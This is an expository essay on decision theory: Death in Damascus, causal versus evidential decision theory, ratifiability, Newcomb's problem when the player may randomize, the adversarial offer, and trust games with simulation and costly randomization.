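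They add that someone could exploit this reasoning to take Carl's money, but they don't say how. Arbital has an example. While picking a city, the man may also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. A follower of CDT who doesn't revise his beliefs as he decides thinks he is at least 50% likely to live, so the ticket seems to be worth at least $5.50. Once he has chosen, he sees that it is worthless and sells it back for a cent, losing 99 cents. Yet he would refuse to pay a dollar for the coin, even though using it would have made the ticket worth $5.50.

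### Can Death foresee how indecision ends?

Defenders of CDT have asked what exactly Death is supposed to foresee. Schwarz's 2017 reply, a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, starts from a follower of CDT who has deliberated until he is perfectly undecided and relies on a tie-break in his head. Ahmed's story requires Death to foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz considers all four combinations:

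| What Death foresees | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stays undecided: 5 | Buys the coin: 5 − *f* | CDT |
| Only the coin | Stays undecided: 5 | Picks a city: 0 | CDT |
| Only the tie-break | Stays undecided: 0 | Buys the coin: 5 − *f* | EDT |
| Both | Stays undecided: 0 | Picks a city: 0 | Neither |

So EDT does better than CDT in one case and worse in two, but this count slightly overstates CDT's advantage. When Death can't foresee the tie-break, the follower of EDT does worse only because staying undecided isn't on his list of options. If it were, he would see that it is worth 5 and choose it. And since Ahmed specified a Death who foresees only the tie-break, defenders of CDT still need an answer for that case.

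Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there, and that no choice or state of indecision is stable. In Skyrms's model, the man compares each option with his current prospects, which are normally the average worth of the two cities. But indecision can be worth less than that average, for example if being undecided caused severe pain. Here, an undecided man can be certain that Death has foreseen how the tie will break, so his indecision is worth 0. Each city seems worth 5 and the coin 5 − *f*, so he has reason to stop being undecided. He can't settle on a city, for the usual reason. He can't settle on the coin either, because once he is sure of buying it, riding straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee.

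Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant wants the man's arms in exchange for the coin. A follower of EDT would still make the trade if he prefers an even chance of living without arms to certain death. But a man who is fairly sure he will make the trade can reason that Death doesn't know where the coin will send him. He could then refuse the trade and ride to Aleppo with the same chance of survival, keeping his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that neither city is.

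The weakness of the argument about the arms is that a man has an even chance in Aleppo only if he doesn't try to take it, because Death will have foreseen the trip if he rides there to save his arms.

Schwarz says that when no state is stable, decision theory may give no answer, or it may need an extra rule. One possible rule ranks the unstable states by what each is worth to someone who is in it. Being set on the coin is worth 5 − *f*, while being set on a city, or undecided, is worth 0. By this rule the man should buy the coin at any fee under 5, the same conclusion as under EDT.

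### How could Death know?

Lu accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but questions the setup of his example. If the man can randomize for free, it is sensible to refuse to pay. On Harper's view, deliberating has already made him a chance device, and if the fee is a penny, he could toss that penny instead of paying it. Ahmed therefore has to assume that Death can foresee the results of all the free methods, and the man needs some reason to believe this.

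Lu considers two explanations of how Death could predict the man's choice. The first is that Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour. Lu objects that meeting Death is unlike anything in that past. If the man had been through this before, he would probably be dead, and if he had often survived, he would have no reason to think that Death predicts well. The second is that Death might simulate the man's thinking, starting from the same beliefs and desires. Lu replies that the simulation would reach the same balance point as the man and stop. Lu argues that since the man can't tell at that point what he will do, even a perfect simulation of his deliberation can't predict it.

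Neither objection seems decisive. Death could learn from his meetings with other people. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and uses data from other players to predict its current opponent. Over about 2.2 million reported games up to October 2020, it won 61% more often than it lost. As for the simulation, a predictor who has modelled whatever breaks the tie could foresee the man's choice even if it surprises him. For example, he might always break ties by choosing the city that comes first alphabetically, without noticing that he does so.

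Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that the man should pay. Suppose a goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced by watching each kicker's muscles and face. You have a gadget with a button that randomizes the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar on your hand. You should clearly press the button just as you kick. CDT also recommends this, because pressing it makes the goalkeeper's observations useless.

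Now suppose that the goalkeeper makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, but succeeds just as often. Lu thinks the gadget would then give you no advantage and would still leave you with a scar. Death is like this goalkeeper because he has already filled in his book. According to Lu, people who want to buy the coin are imagining a goalkeeper who is still watching.

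That may well be part of the coin's appeal. But the closed-eyes case is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who would buy the coin, because it has the same structure. If the 99% record applies to kickers without the gadget, 1% of them score, compared with half of those who press the button.

Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly against Death but blames the unfavorable situation they are in. After all, one could invent a demon that punishes anyone who deliberates as CDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of comparison. They agree that punishing agents for the theory they use is unfair, but see nothing unfair in responding to a prediction of what an agent will do.

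### The adversarial offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a follower of CDT can walk away without losing anything but pays to play anyway. That option makes it harder to blame a poor result on the situation.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. For now, the buyer has no way of randomizing that she can't foresee.

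Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money. On average he gets 75 cents for his dollar, so he loses 25 cents. Declining costs nothing, so a follower of EDT declines.

A follower of CDT starts from his beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the $3. By CDT's standard that box is worth at least

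½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, not only 75%. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents, and she would make 5.5 cents from him on average. The buyer is therefore safe only if he is completely unpredictable, so doubts about perfect prediction don't protect CDT here. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code. Neal says the problem may be unrealizable for some other reason, but leaves the question open.

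Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to declining the boxes, and he expects to buy one. On Monday he judges that purchase as an outsider would and expects it to lose him 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

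In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT also changes his mind. Before the prediction, he wants to commit to taking one box, but afterwards he takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the prediction explains this change, since he can influence it only beforehand. But no prediction is made between Monday and Tuesday that could explain the buyer's change. They consider a version of CDT that follows whatever policy the buyer would have committed to on Monday. This version saves the 20 cents, but it makes no difference to the original offer, which involves only one decision. They call that offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

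In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that they have attacked the wrong version of CDT. He thinks an option should look best at the moment of choice, not just before deliberation starts. Buying either box fails this test, because settling on a box is evidence that it is empty. Declining also fails, because it is evidence that both boxes are full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than a follower of EDT and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. In that case, Schwarz sees little harm in the buyer paying 20 cents to prevent a stupid purchase he expects to make.

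The reasoning about Monday has an odd consequence for the man in Damascus. Suppose Death has written down the city that the man would pick if left to himself. The merchant arrives the evening before and offers, for the fee *f*, to carry him to whichever city the coin selects. The man sees tomorrow's choice as one that Death has foreseen, so he values choosing for himself at 0 and the merchant's offer at 5 − *f*. If he follows CDT, he accepts at any fee under 5. But if the merchant arrives at the moment of choice, the same man refuses, although the entry in Death's book is the same.

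### What a free coin changes

Suppose the buyer has a free coin that the seller can't predict, and he uses it to choose between the boxes. If she predicted that he would take one of them, the $3 is in the other. He finds it half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If she predicted that he would take neither, both are full and he gains $2. So the coin turns an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of at least 50. A follower of EDT would take the coin and would pay up to 50 cents for it.

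This gain depends on the seller filling a box even when she can't tell which one he will take. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a seller who predicts each act with a probability equal to the fourth power of the buyer's probability of doing it. If he picks a box by tossing a fair coin, she predicts each choice with probability 1/16 and leaves both boxes empty the other 7/8 of the time, so he loses 81 cents on average.

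Against the original seller, the coin is clearly worth using, but standard CDT doesn't require the buyer to use it. Under CDT, the toss is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that she predicted box 1 and a 40% chance that she predicted box 2. Box 2 is then worth 80 cents to him, box 1 20 cents and the coin 50 cents, so he takes box 2.

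If the boxes look equally good to the buyer, he is indifferent between them and the coin. He may toss the coin, but a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can still profit from him. An extra cent in box 1 would make a buyer with evenly balanced beliefs prefer that box to the coin.

Ratificationist versions of CDT are stricter because they require a ratifiable choice. As Schwarz explains, taking box 1, taking box 2 and declining are all unratifiable. If the buyer has a free coin whose result the seller can't foresee, his only ratifiable option is to take each box half the time. A buyer who settles on this thinks each box is 50% likely to contain the $3, so he values either box or the coin at 50 cents and declining at 0. Adding a cent to box 1 changes the odds only slightly. If the seller picks her forecast at random using the buyer's odds, the boxes are equally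 good when he takes box 1 with probability 3.01/6, or about 50.17%.

But tossing the coin is ratifiable only if the coin is free. If it costs anything, a buyer who has settled on tossing it would rather take a box and save the fee, so tossing it isn't ratifiable, and neither is any other option. A ratificationist in Damascus has the same problem if the merchant's coin is the only one Death can't predict.

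Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues have a similar worry about theories of learning. Even if agents can nearly always randomize independently in practice, they find it odd for a theory to depend on the exceptions being rare.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another repair, which replaces the buyer's single estimate of what is in the boxes with several. On one estimate box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is. If he judges each option by its least favourable estimate, neither box is worth a dollar, and he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends.

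Under the same rule, the coin is worth buying at any price below 50 cents, because the toss is worth at least that much on every estimate. In Damascus, each city is worth close to 0 on its least favourable estimate, while Ahmed's coin is worth 5 − *f* on every estimate. A CDT follower who uses this pessimistic rule would therefore pay the merchant, as Soares and Levinstein allowed that some version of CDT might.

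## Newcomb's problem when the player may randomize

The man in Damascus loses by either pure choice, so he needs a coin to have any chance. In Newcomb's problem, one pure choice already pays a million dollars, and a player randomizes to try to get a little more. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published the problem, prevented this by adding a rule that the predictor withholds the million if it predicts that the player will randomize.

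The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick's paper on it appeared in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left that box empty otherwise. She knows all this, and that the predictor is almost never wrong.

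| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. A follower of EDT takes one, because one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, then under EDT one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*R* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *R*), so one-boxing is better whenever *R* is above 50.05%. Readers of *Scientific American* also disagreed. Nozick reviewed their letters about the problem, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed his comments. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

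In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the player will consciously randomize, for example by flipping a coin or letting her choice depend on whether the next thing she sees is blue. The 1974 column repeats the rule for any choice based on a random event. Under this rule, a player who one-boxes with probability *p* expects 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is $500 for a fair coin and never more than $1,000.

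### What the clause prevents

Suppose we delete the clause. The problem is now incomplete, because it doesn't tell us what the predictor does when it foresees odds instead of a choice. If it fills the opaque box with probability *q*, the player expects

1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

so everything depends on how *q* responds to *p*.

Under the simplest rule, the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier choice. A player who one-boxes with 51% probability is then sure of the million and has a 49% chance of getting the extra $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490. At 50.1%, her average rises to $1,000,499. She can get as close to $1,000,500 as she likes, but she reaches it only if the predictor also fills the box when the odds are exactly even.

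The extra $500 from randomizing depends on the amount in the transparent box. If that box held $900,000, one-boxing for certain would still pay more than two-boxing for certain, but a 51% coin would be worth $1,441,000. Against such a coin, the predictor forecasts one-boxing and is wrong 49% of the time, which contradicts the premise that it almost never errs. Nozick's clause lets the predictor correctly forecast that the player will toss a coin.

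There are gentler ways to remove the profit. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a 2005 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supposes that a predictor who foresees one-boxing with probability *p* fills the box with the same probability *p*. As with Death, a single simulation with its own coin would produce this rule. There are then four cases:

- She takes one box and it is full, with probability *p*², for $1,000,000.
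- She takes both and the opaque box is full, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for $1,001,000.
- She takes one box and it is empty, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for nothing.
- She takes both and the opaque box is empty, with probability (1 − *p*)², for $1,000.

The player's average payoff in dollars is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of one-boxing, and it is highest at *p* = 1. Moving one percentage point from one-boxing to two-boxing gains her $10 and costs her $10,000. A reader objected that the predictor can't forecast a coin perfectly. Aaronson replied that it doesn't need to, since knowing the odds is enough to make one-boxing the best policy. Another commenter, Boaz, compared the player to someone who freely chooses a circuit, possibly a probabilistic one, hands it to the predictor, and is then bound by it.

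When a student raised the coin again in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson gave the same calculation and concluded that randomness doesn't fundamentally change the paradox. That is true under his rule for filling the box, but if the predictor fills it according to whichever choice is likelier, a coin beats both pure choices.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that Nozick's clause "violates algorithm-independence", meaning that the payoff depends on how the player reaches her choice as well as on what she chooses. It proposes replacing the clause with a predictor that can foresee coin flips. The player then gets $1,000,000 when the coin selects one box and $1,000 when it selects both, so her average payoff is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), the same as under Aaronson's rule.

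In Death in Damascus, the man's payoff depends on whether his choice matches the forecast, so a coin is useless if Death can foresee how it lands. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the forecast adds a million or nothing, the choice adds a thousand or nothing, and neither amount depends on the other. The player's average payoff therefore depends only on how often she gets each amount. Hiding how the coin lands from the predictor gains her nothing unless the predictor also responds to her odds in a way she can exploit.

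A predictor that tries harder to be accurate can be easier to exploit. Neal considers one that runs three independent simulations of the player and goes with the majority. At least two of them one-box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Substituting this into the player's payoff and setting the slope to zero gives *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000, so the best chance of one-boxing is about 0.99983. She takes both boxes about once in 6,000 plays, which earns her an average of 17 cents per play. The predictor wrongly leaves the box empty only when two of the simulations take both boxes, which happens about once in 12 million plays and costs her an average of 8 cents per play. Her net gain is about 8 cents. The gain is larger when the transparent box holds more money. With $100,000 in it, she should one-box 98.3% of the time and would gain about $843.

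With a single simulation, the chance of an empty box rises in proportion to the player's probability of two-boxing. With a majority vote over several simulations, a small probability of two-boxing rarely changes the prediction, and adding simulations lets the player two-box more often without much risk. With 101 simulations, the player should one-box only about 70% of the time. As the number of simulations grows, the majority rule approaches the likelier-choice rule and the profit approaches $500.

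| How the predictor fills the opaque box | Best chance of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever one-boxing is likelier | Just over 50% | Almost $1,000,500 |
| By a majority of 101 simulations | About 70% | About $1,000,287 |
| By a majority of three simulations | About 99.983% | $1,000,000.08 |
| With the player's own probability of one-boxing | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| By foreseeing the coin | 100% | $1,000,000 |
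| Never for a randomizer (Nozick) | 100% | $1,000,000 |

These policies are the best ones to adopt in advance. A follower of CDT who regards the opaque box as already full or empty doesn't adopt any of them, because each percentage point of probability given to one-boxing lowers the expected payoff by $10, whatever the box contains. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice under all six rules. A player who uses a 51% coin is therefore tempted again to ignore the result, this time for a gain of $1,000.

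### What accuracy means when players randomize

Neal calls Nozick's clause an "unmotivated restriction". People often randomize, for example in games, and it would seem odd if the predictor emptied the box because the player had used logarithms in her reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who uses logarithms can still be perfectly predictable, while a coin flip can make the prediction wrong. This difference is a reason to specify how the predictor handles a coin flip, but Aaronson's and Arbital's rules do so without treating randomizers as a special class.

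Randomizing also affects what it means to call the predictor accurate. Suppose half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart forecasts each player's more likely choice. It is right about 80% of the players who take one box and 80% of those who take both. To an outside observer, it looks like an ordinary Newcomb predictor with 80% accuracy.

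A player who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 knows more than the observer, because she can deduce that the predictor expected one-boxing and that the million is there. The forecast is then certainly right if her coin selects one box and certainly wrong if it selects both. She therefore fails the usual accuracy condition, which requires her confidence in the forecast to be 80% in each case, given everything she knows about herself. Neal suggests a weaker condition for randomizers, that her confidence should be 80% before she sees how the coin lands. She meets this condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

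The stronger condition matters because EDT's case for one-boxing depends on it. For this player, the coin's odds are the evidence that the box is full, and the result of the toss adds none. So after the toss, a follower of EDT would be just as pleased as a follower of CDT to see the coin select both boxes. Under this predictor, the first group averages $1,000,200 and the second $800. A player does best with odds that lead the predictor to fill the box and a toss that then selects both boxes.

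Neal thinks that all this can usually be ignored, because the standard arguments lead a player to prefer either one box or two, and someone who is indifferent can pick either. That holds under Aaronson's rule, but the player has a financial reason to randomize under the likelier-choice rule, which Neal mentions only in a footnote.

### A player who may be a simulation

Neal's paper more broadly tries to settle Newcomb's problem by asking how a predictor could actually work. A predictor could feasibly sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and rely on how others in each category have chosen. Neal argues that a player who faces such a predictor should take both boxes. Randomizing wouldn't help her in any case, because the predictor knows her category but not her plans, so adopting a 51% coin doesn't cause it to fill the box.

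For accuracy of around 99.99%, Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, as Neal assumes, she can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Aaronson's 2005 post offers the same idea as a way to justify one-boxing without believing that choices affect the past. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real player's box. With even chances of being either, one-boxing is better by

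½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500,

so even a follower of CDT should take one box. This requires the simulated player to care about what the real one receives. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose that she wouldn't, but if she didn't, CDT would recommend two-boxing as usual.

With three simulations, she has a one-in-four chance of being real. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

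¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000.

This is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000, the same condition that gave the best advance policy. The odds are also stable, because if she leaned a little further towards one-boxing, two-boxing would start to look better, and vice versa.

In the earlier problem with the black and white boxes, the ratifiable odds earned far less than the best odds. The gap disappears here because a player who may be a simulation counts her influence on the forecast among the effects of her choice. Neal also takes the result as evidence against treating the real and simulated players as one person who necessarily makes one choice, since there would be no 8 cents to gain if they always acted alike.

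### When causal reasoning becomes a coin toss

Nozick's clause applies to players who randomize consciously. Neal describes a problem in which someone could end up randomizing just by following CDT, without ever deciding to. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem discussed by Arif Ahmed, called Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening anything, the player must bet on the forecast. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

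| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. A follower of EDT takes one box and bets "right", which is worth $85. A follower of CDT who chooses a whole plan in advance rejects this plan because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more, whatever was predicted. For the same reason, she rejects taking both and betting "right" in favour of taking one and betting "wrong". Whichever of the two remaining plans she expects to follow, the other looks better. If she expects to take both boxes, taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $15, compared with a certain $75 for taking one and betting "wrong". If she expects to take one, taking both and betting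 "wrong" is worth $135.

Suppose she isn't allowed to toss a coin or randomize in her head. Neal imagines that she has a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". Her choice is the number displayed when a hidden timer runs out. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she can't judge exactly when they end. While the display shows "1", she grows more confident that she will take one box, and therefore that the predictor expected this. Taking both starts to look better, so she presses the button. Soon the opposite reasoning leads her to press it again. She spends about half the time on each number, and as far as she can tell, the final choice is random.

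Neal concludes that banning randomization in this problem amounts to banning CDT, so the problem could no longer be used to test CDT. Another difficulty arises if the player's final choice really is unpredictable. She keeps switching around the point where both plans are worth $75, and they are equal only if she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. But if the forecasts are equally likely, the prediction will match an independent choice only half the time, whatever her odds of choosing each option. The problem needs a predictor that is right more than 75% of the time, since otherwise nobody would have reason to bet "right". Neal infers that no ordinary predictor could set this problem for followers of CDT. Only a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts could predict when she will press the button.

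That last step seems too quick, since a choice can feel random to the person making it and still follow a pattern. Aaronson wrote a simple program to predict which of two keys a person would type next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time for most people who tried it. Neal's predictor has a harder task, though, because it has to finish before the player presses anything, while Aaronson's program could learn from the keys a person had already typed.

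If the predictor simulates the player's thoughts, the instability is no longer a problem for CDT. She may be the simulation, so taking one box may cause the $100 to be there. Taking one box and betting "right" is then ratifiable and worth almost $125, and no other plan in Ahmed's version can be worth more.

### Why a predictor might distrust a coin

Nozick gave his predictor no motive for emptying a randomizer's box. A predictor with something at stake could have one, as a trust game from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, shows. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, with which he can make a profit of $40,000. He acts through a robot, which either cooperates by splitting the profit or defects by stealing the loan. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

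| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does better by sending one that steals, so she walks out and neither of them makes anything. If she can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot, and the simulation shows what it will do even when it decides by flipping a coin, both can profit. In one equilibrium at these payoffs, Bob sends a reliable robot 98% of the time and a thief 2% of the time, while Alice runs the simulation 80% of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without checking. She makes $17,600 on average and he makes $20,000.

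The result changes if the simulation reveals the robot's odds but not how its coin will land. Bob can reason as follows:

1. Alice would trust a robot that always cooperates. She would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, since she would still expect to make $18,800.
2. If the robot cooperates with probability *c*, trusting it is worth 120*c* − 100 to her, in thousands. This stays above zero until *c* falls to 100/120, or about 83.3%.
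3. By the time she sees the odds, she has already paid for the simulation, so the cost no longer affects her decision. Bob can therefore send the 83.3% robot, which raises his own expected payoff from $20,000 to about $33,300.
4. Alice can foresee this. She would break even on the loan and be out the $2,000, so she doesn't run the simulation.
5. Without the simulation, she can only trust blindly or walk out. If she trusted blindly, Bob would send a thief, so she walks out.

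The ability to randomize has cost Bob his $20,000. He would be better off if he could send only robots that always do the same thing.

Alice would also be better off if she could commit to a version of Nozick's clause and walk out on every robot that randomizes. Bob would then have no reason to randomize, and the profitable equilibrium would return. But it would be hard to convince Bob that she would do it, because once she faces a 99% robot, walking out means giving up an expected $18,800.

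Alice objects to Bob making his robot slightly more likely to cheat, however, not to randomness itself. If she could commit herself to a rule, accepting only robots that cooperate at least 99% of the time would protect her almost as well. Aaronson's rule, under which she would trust each robot with a probability equal to its chance of cooperating, would not. Bob would do best with a robot that cooperates 62.5% of the time. He would expect $31,250, and Alice would lose about $15,600 on average, even before paying for the simulation. The rule works in Newcomb's problem because the player has little to gain from two-boxing compared with the million she puts at risk, whereas here a thief gains five times as much as an honest partner.

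Kovařík and colleagues also found a way to preserve trust without any such commitment. They give Alice a third option, partial trust, such as secretly registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially. Partial trust pays Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000.

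Bob can no longer lower *c* so far that full trust is worth nothing to Alice, because she would switch to partial trust before that. In thousands of dollars, full trust is worth 120*c* − 100 to her and partial trust is worth 35*c* − 25, so she switches when *c* falls below 75/85, or about 88%. Bob stops there because her switch would cut his expected payoff from about $29,400 to $11,800. A robot with *c* at 88% is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which is more than the cost of simulating it.

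In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot and occasionally a thief. Alice sometimes runs the simulation and sometimes gives partial trust without running it. If the simulation costs $2,000, Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works more generally if partial trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust and Bob gains enough from being fully trusted. But they also prove that if the robot can see what Alice has chosen before it acts, reading its odds never produces an equilibrium that is better for both Alice and Bob.

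## When randomizing is itself punished

A free coin gives the man in Damascus a stable choice, but by CDT's standard tossing it is only as good as going to either city. Any charge for the toss makes it worse than going to either one, as the fee did for Ahmed's coin.

According to Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018), Reed Richter showed in 1984 that an agent can be left without a stable mixture whenever randomizing has a cost. Skyrms lists three ways a demon could do this to its victim: randomizing might be expensive, the demon might foresee that she will randomize, or it might foresee how the coin will land. In the first case, Skyrms imagines a cost large enough to make a pure choice preferable. Even a cent is enough, because a free coin toss would only tie with the pure choices.

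### Are these cases pathological?

Harper lets CDT make no recommendation when no act is ratifiable, because he regards such problems as "genuinely pathological". Halpern disagrees, because randomizing takes mental effort and there is nothing strange about counting that effort as a disadvantage.

CDT needs another rule if it is to recommend anything in these cases. Skyrms suggests that someone who sees that no option is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest expected payoff at the time. Halpern likewise thinks the agent should follow CDT and accept any later regret. In the Damascus case, a man who follows this advice goes to a city where Death is waiting.

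Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that some choices are plainly rational even when randomizing is impossible or heavily penalized. With our two unequal cities, for instance, a man who can't randomize should go to Aleppo, where he gets 5, and not stay in Damascus for 0. Weirich's rule has two steps:

1. Discard an option if someone who had settled on it would rather switch to another, and no chain of further switches leads back. Each switch in the chain must look at least as good as staying put to the person making it.
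2. Among the remaining options, choose the one that is worth most to someone who has settled on it.

At least one option survives the first step if the list is finite. If you move from each discarded option to the one that beat it, you can never return to an option you have left, so you eventually reach one that survives.

In Newcomb's problem, Weirich's rule discards one-boxing, because a one-boxer would rather take both boxes and a two-boxer would not want to switch back. In Damascus, the rule keeps both cities, because someone set on either one would rather go to the other. It also keeps Ahmed's coin, because someone set on the coin would rather go straight to a city, but someone set on that city would rather have the coin. The second step selects the coin at any fee below 5, so although the rule starts from CDT, it gives the same answer as EDT about the merchant.

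### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomizing

Game theory has the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes games in which players choose computer programs to play for them. Each player's score is the result of the game minus a penalty for the program used. In the paper's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomizes.

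Without these costs, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players make each move a third of the time. With them, it has none:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's score | Player 1 could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizes evenly | Randomizes evenly | −2 | −1, with any fixed move |
| Randomizes evenly | Rock | −2 | 0, with paper |
| Rock | Rock | −1 | 0, with paper |
| Scissors | Rock | −2 | 0, with paper |

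The same reasoning applies to uneven odds. Whatever player 2 does, some fixed move does at least as well against it as any mixture, and its penalty is 1 smaller. So nobody randomizes in an equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and could win by switching.

Halpern notes that any penalty for randomizing has this effect, however small, but his proof needs a small correction. In it, the player responds only to the opponent's most likely move. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 21% and scissors 39%, the player would choose paper, which gains 0.01 on average, even though rock gains 0.18. The proof works if the player instead chooses the best response to the opponent's full mix of moves.

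Halpern and Pass also remove the equilibrium without penalizing randomness itself. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and the program's only source of randomness is a fair coin. After *T* tosses, the probability of any outcome is a whole number divided by 2^*T*, which can never equal one third. A program can toss the coin twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This makes the three moves equally likely, but the program always has some chance of running past the first 10,000 steps.

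However, a program that gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock will do so only about once in 10^3010 games. An opponent who knew this could play paper and gain about that fraction of a point per game. Game theorists call this an approximate equilibrium, since neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching. Halpern and Pass add that if changing programs carries a penalty larger than this gain, the equilibrium becomes exact.

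The same relaxation helps in Damascus. If the coin costs 0.01, a man who has settled on it would gain only 0.01 by switching to a city, while a man who has settled on a city would gain 10 by switching to the other. Ratifiability is a yes-or-no test, and it rejects all three options. A test that measured how unstable each option is would favour the coin, and the man would keep to it if switching cost him more than 0.01.

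### What guarantees a stable choice

Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists, given finitely many pure acts and states of the world, if mixtures of those acts are available and satisfy two conditions:

- **Mixing costs nothing.** In each state of the world, tossing a coin between two acts gives each act's usual outcome with the coin's probability, and nothing else.
- **Evidence mixes too.** If a coin selects act *a* with probability *α* and act *b* otherwise, then settling on the coin makes the probability of any state *s* equal to *α*P(*s* | *a*) + (1 − *α*)P(*s* | *b*).

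A fee violates the condition on costs. Halpern's description of the condition on evidence, that randomizing has no evidential value, can mislead. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, the chance that you have the lesion is 75% if you decide to shoot and 12.5% if you decide to hold fire. Under Halpern's condition, settling on a coin that shoots 60% of the time would put the chance at 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. Shooting and holding fire would then both be worth 0, so the coin would be ratifiable. Joyce's coin violates the condition because it leaves the chance at 30%.

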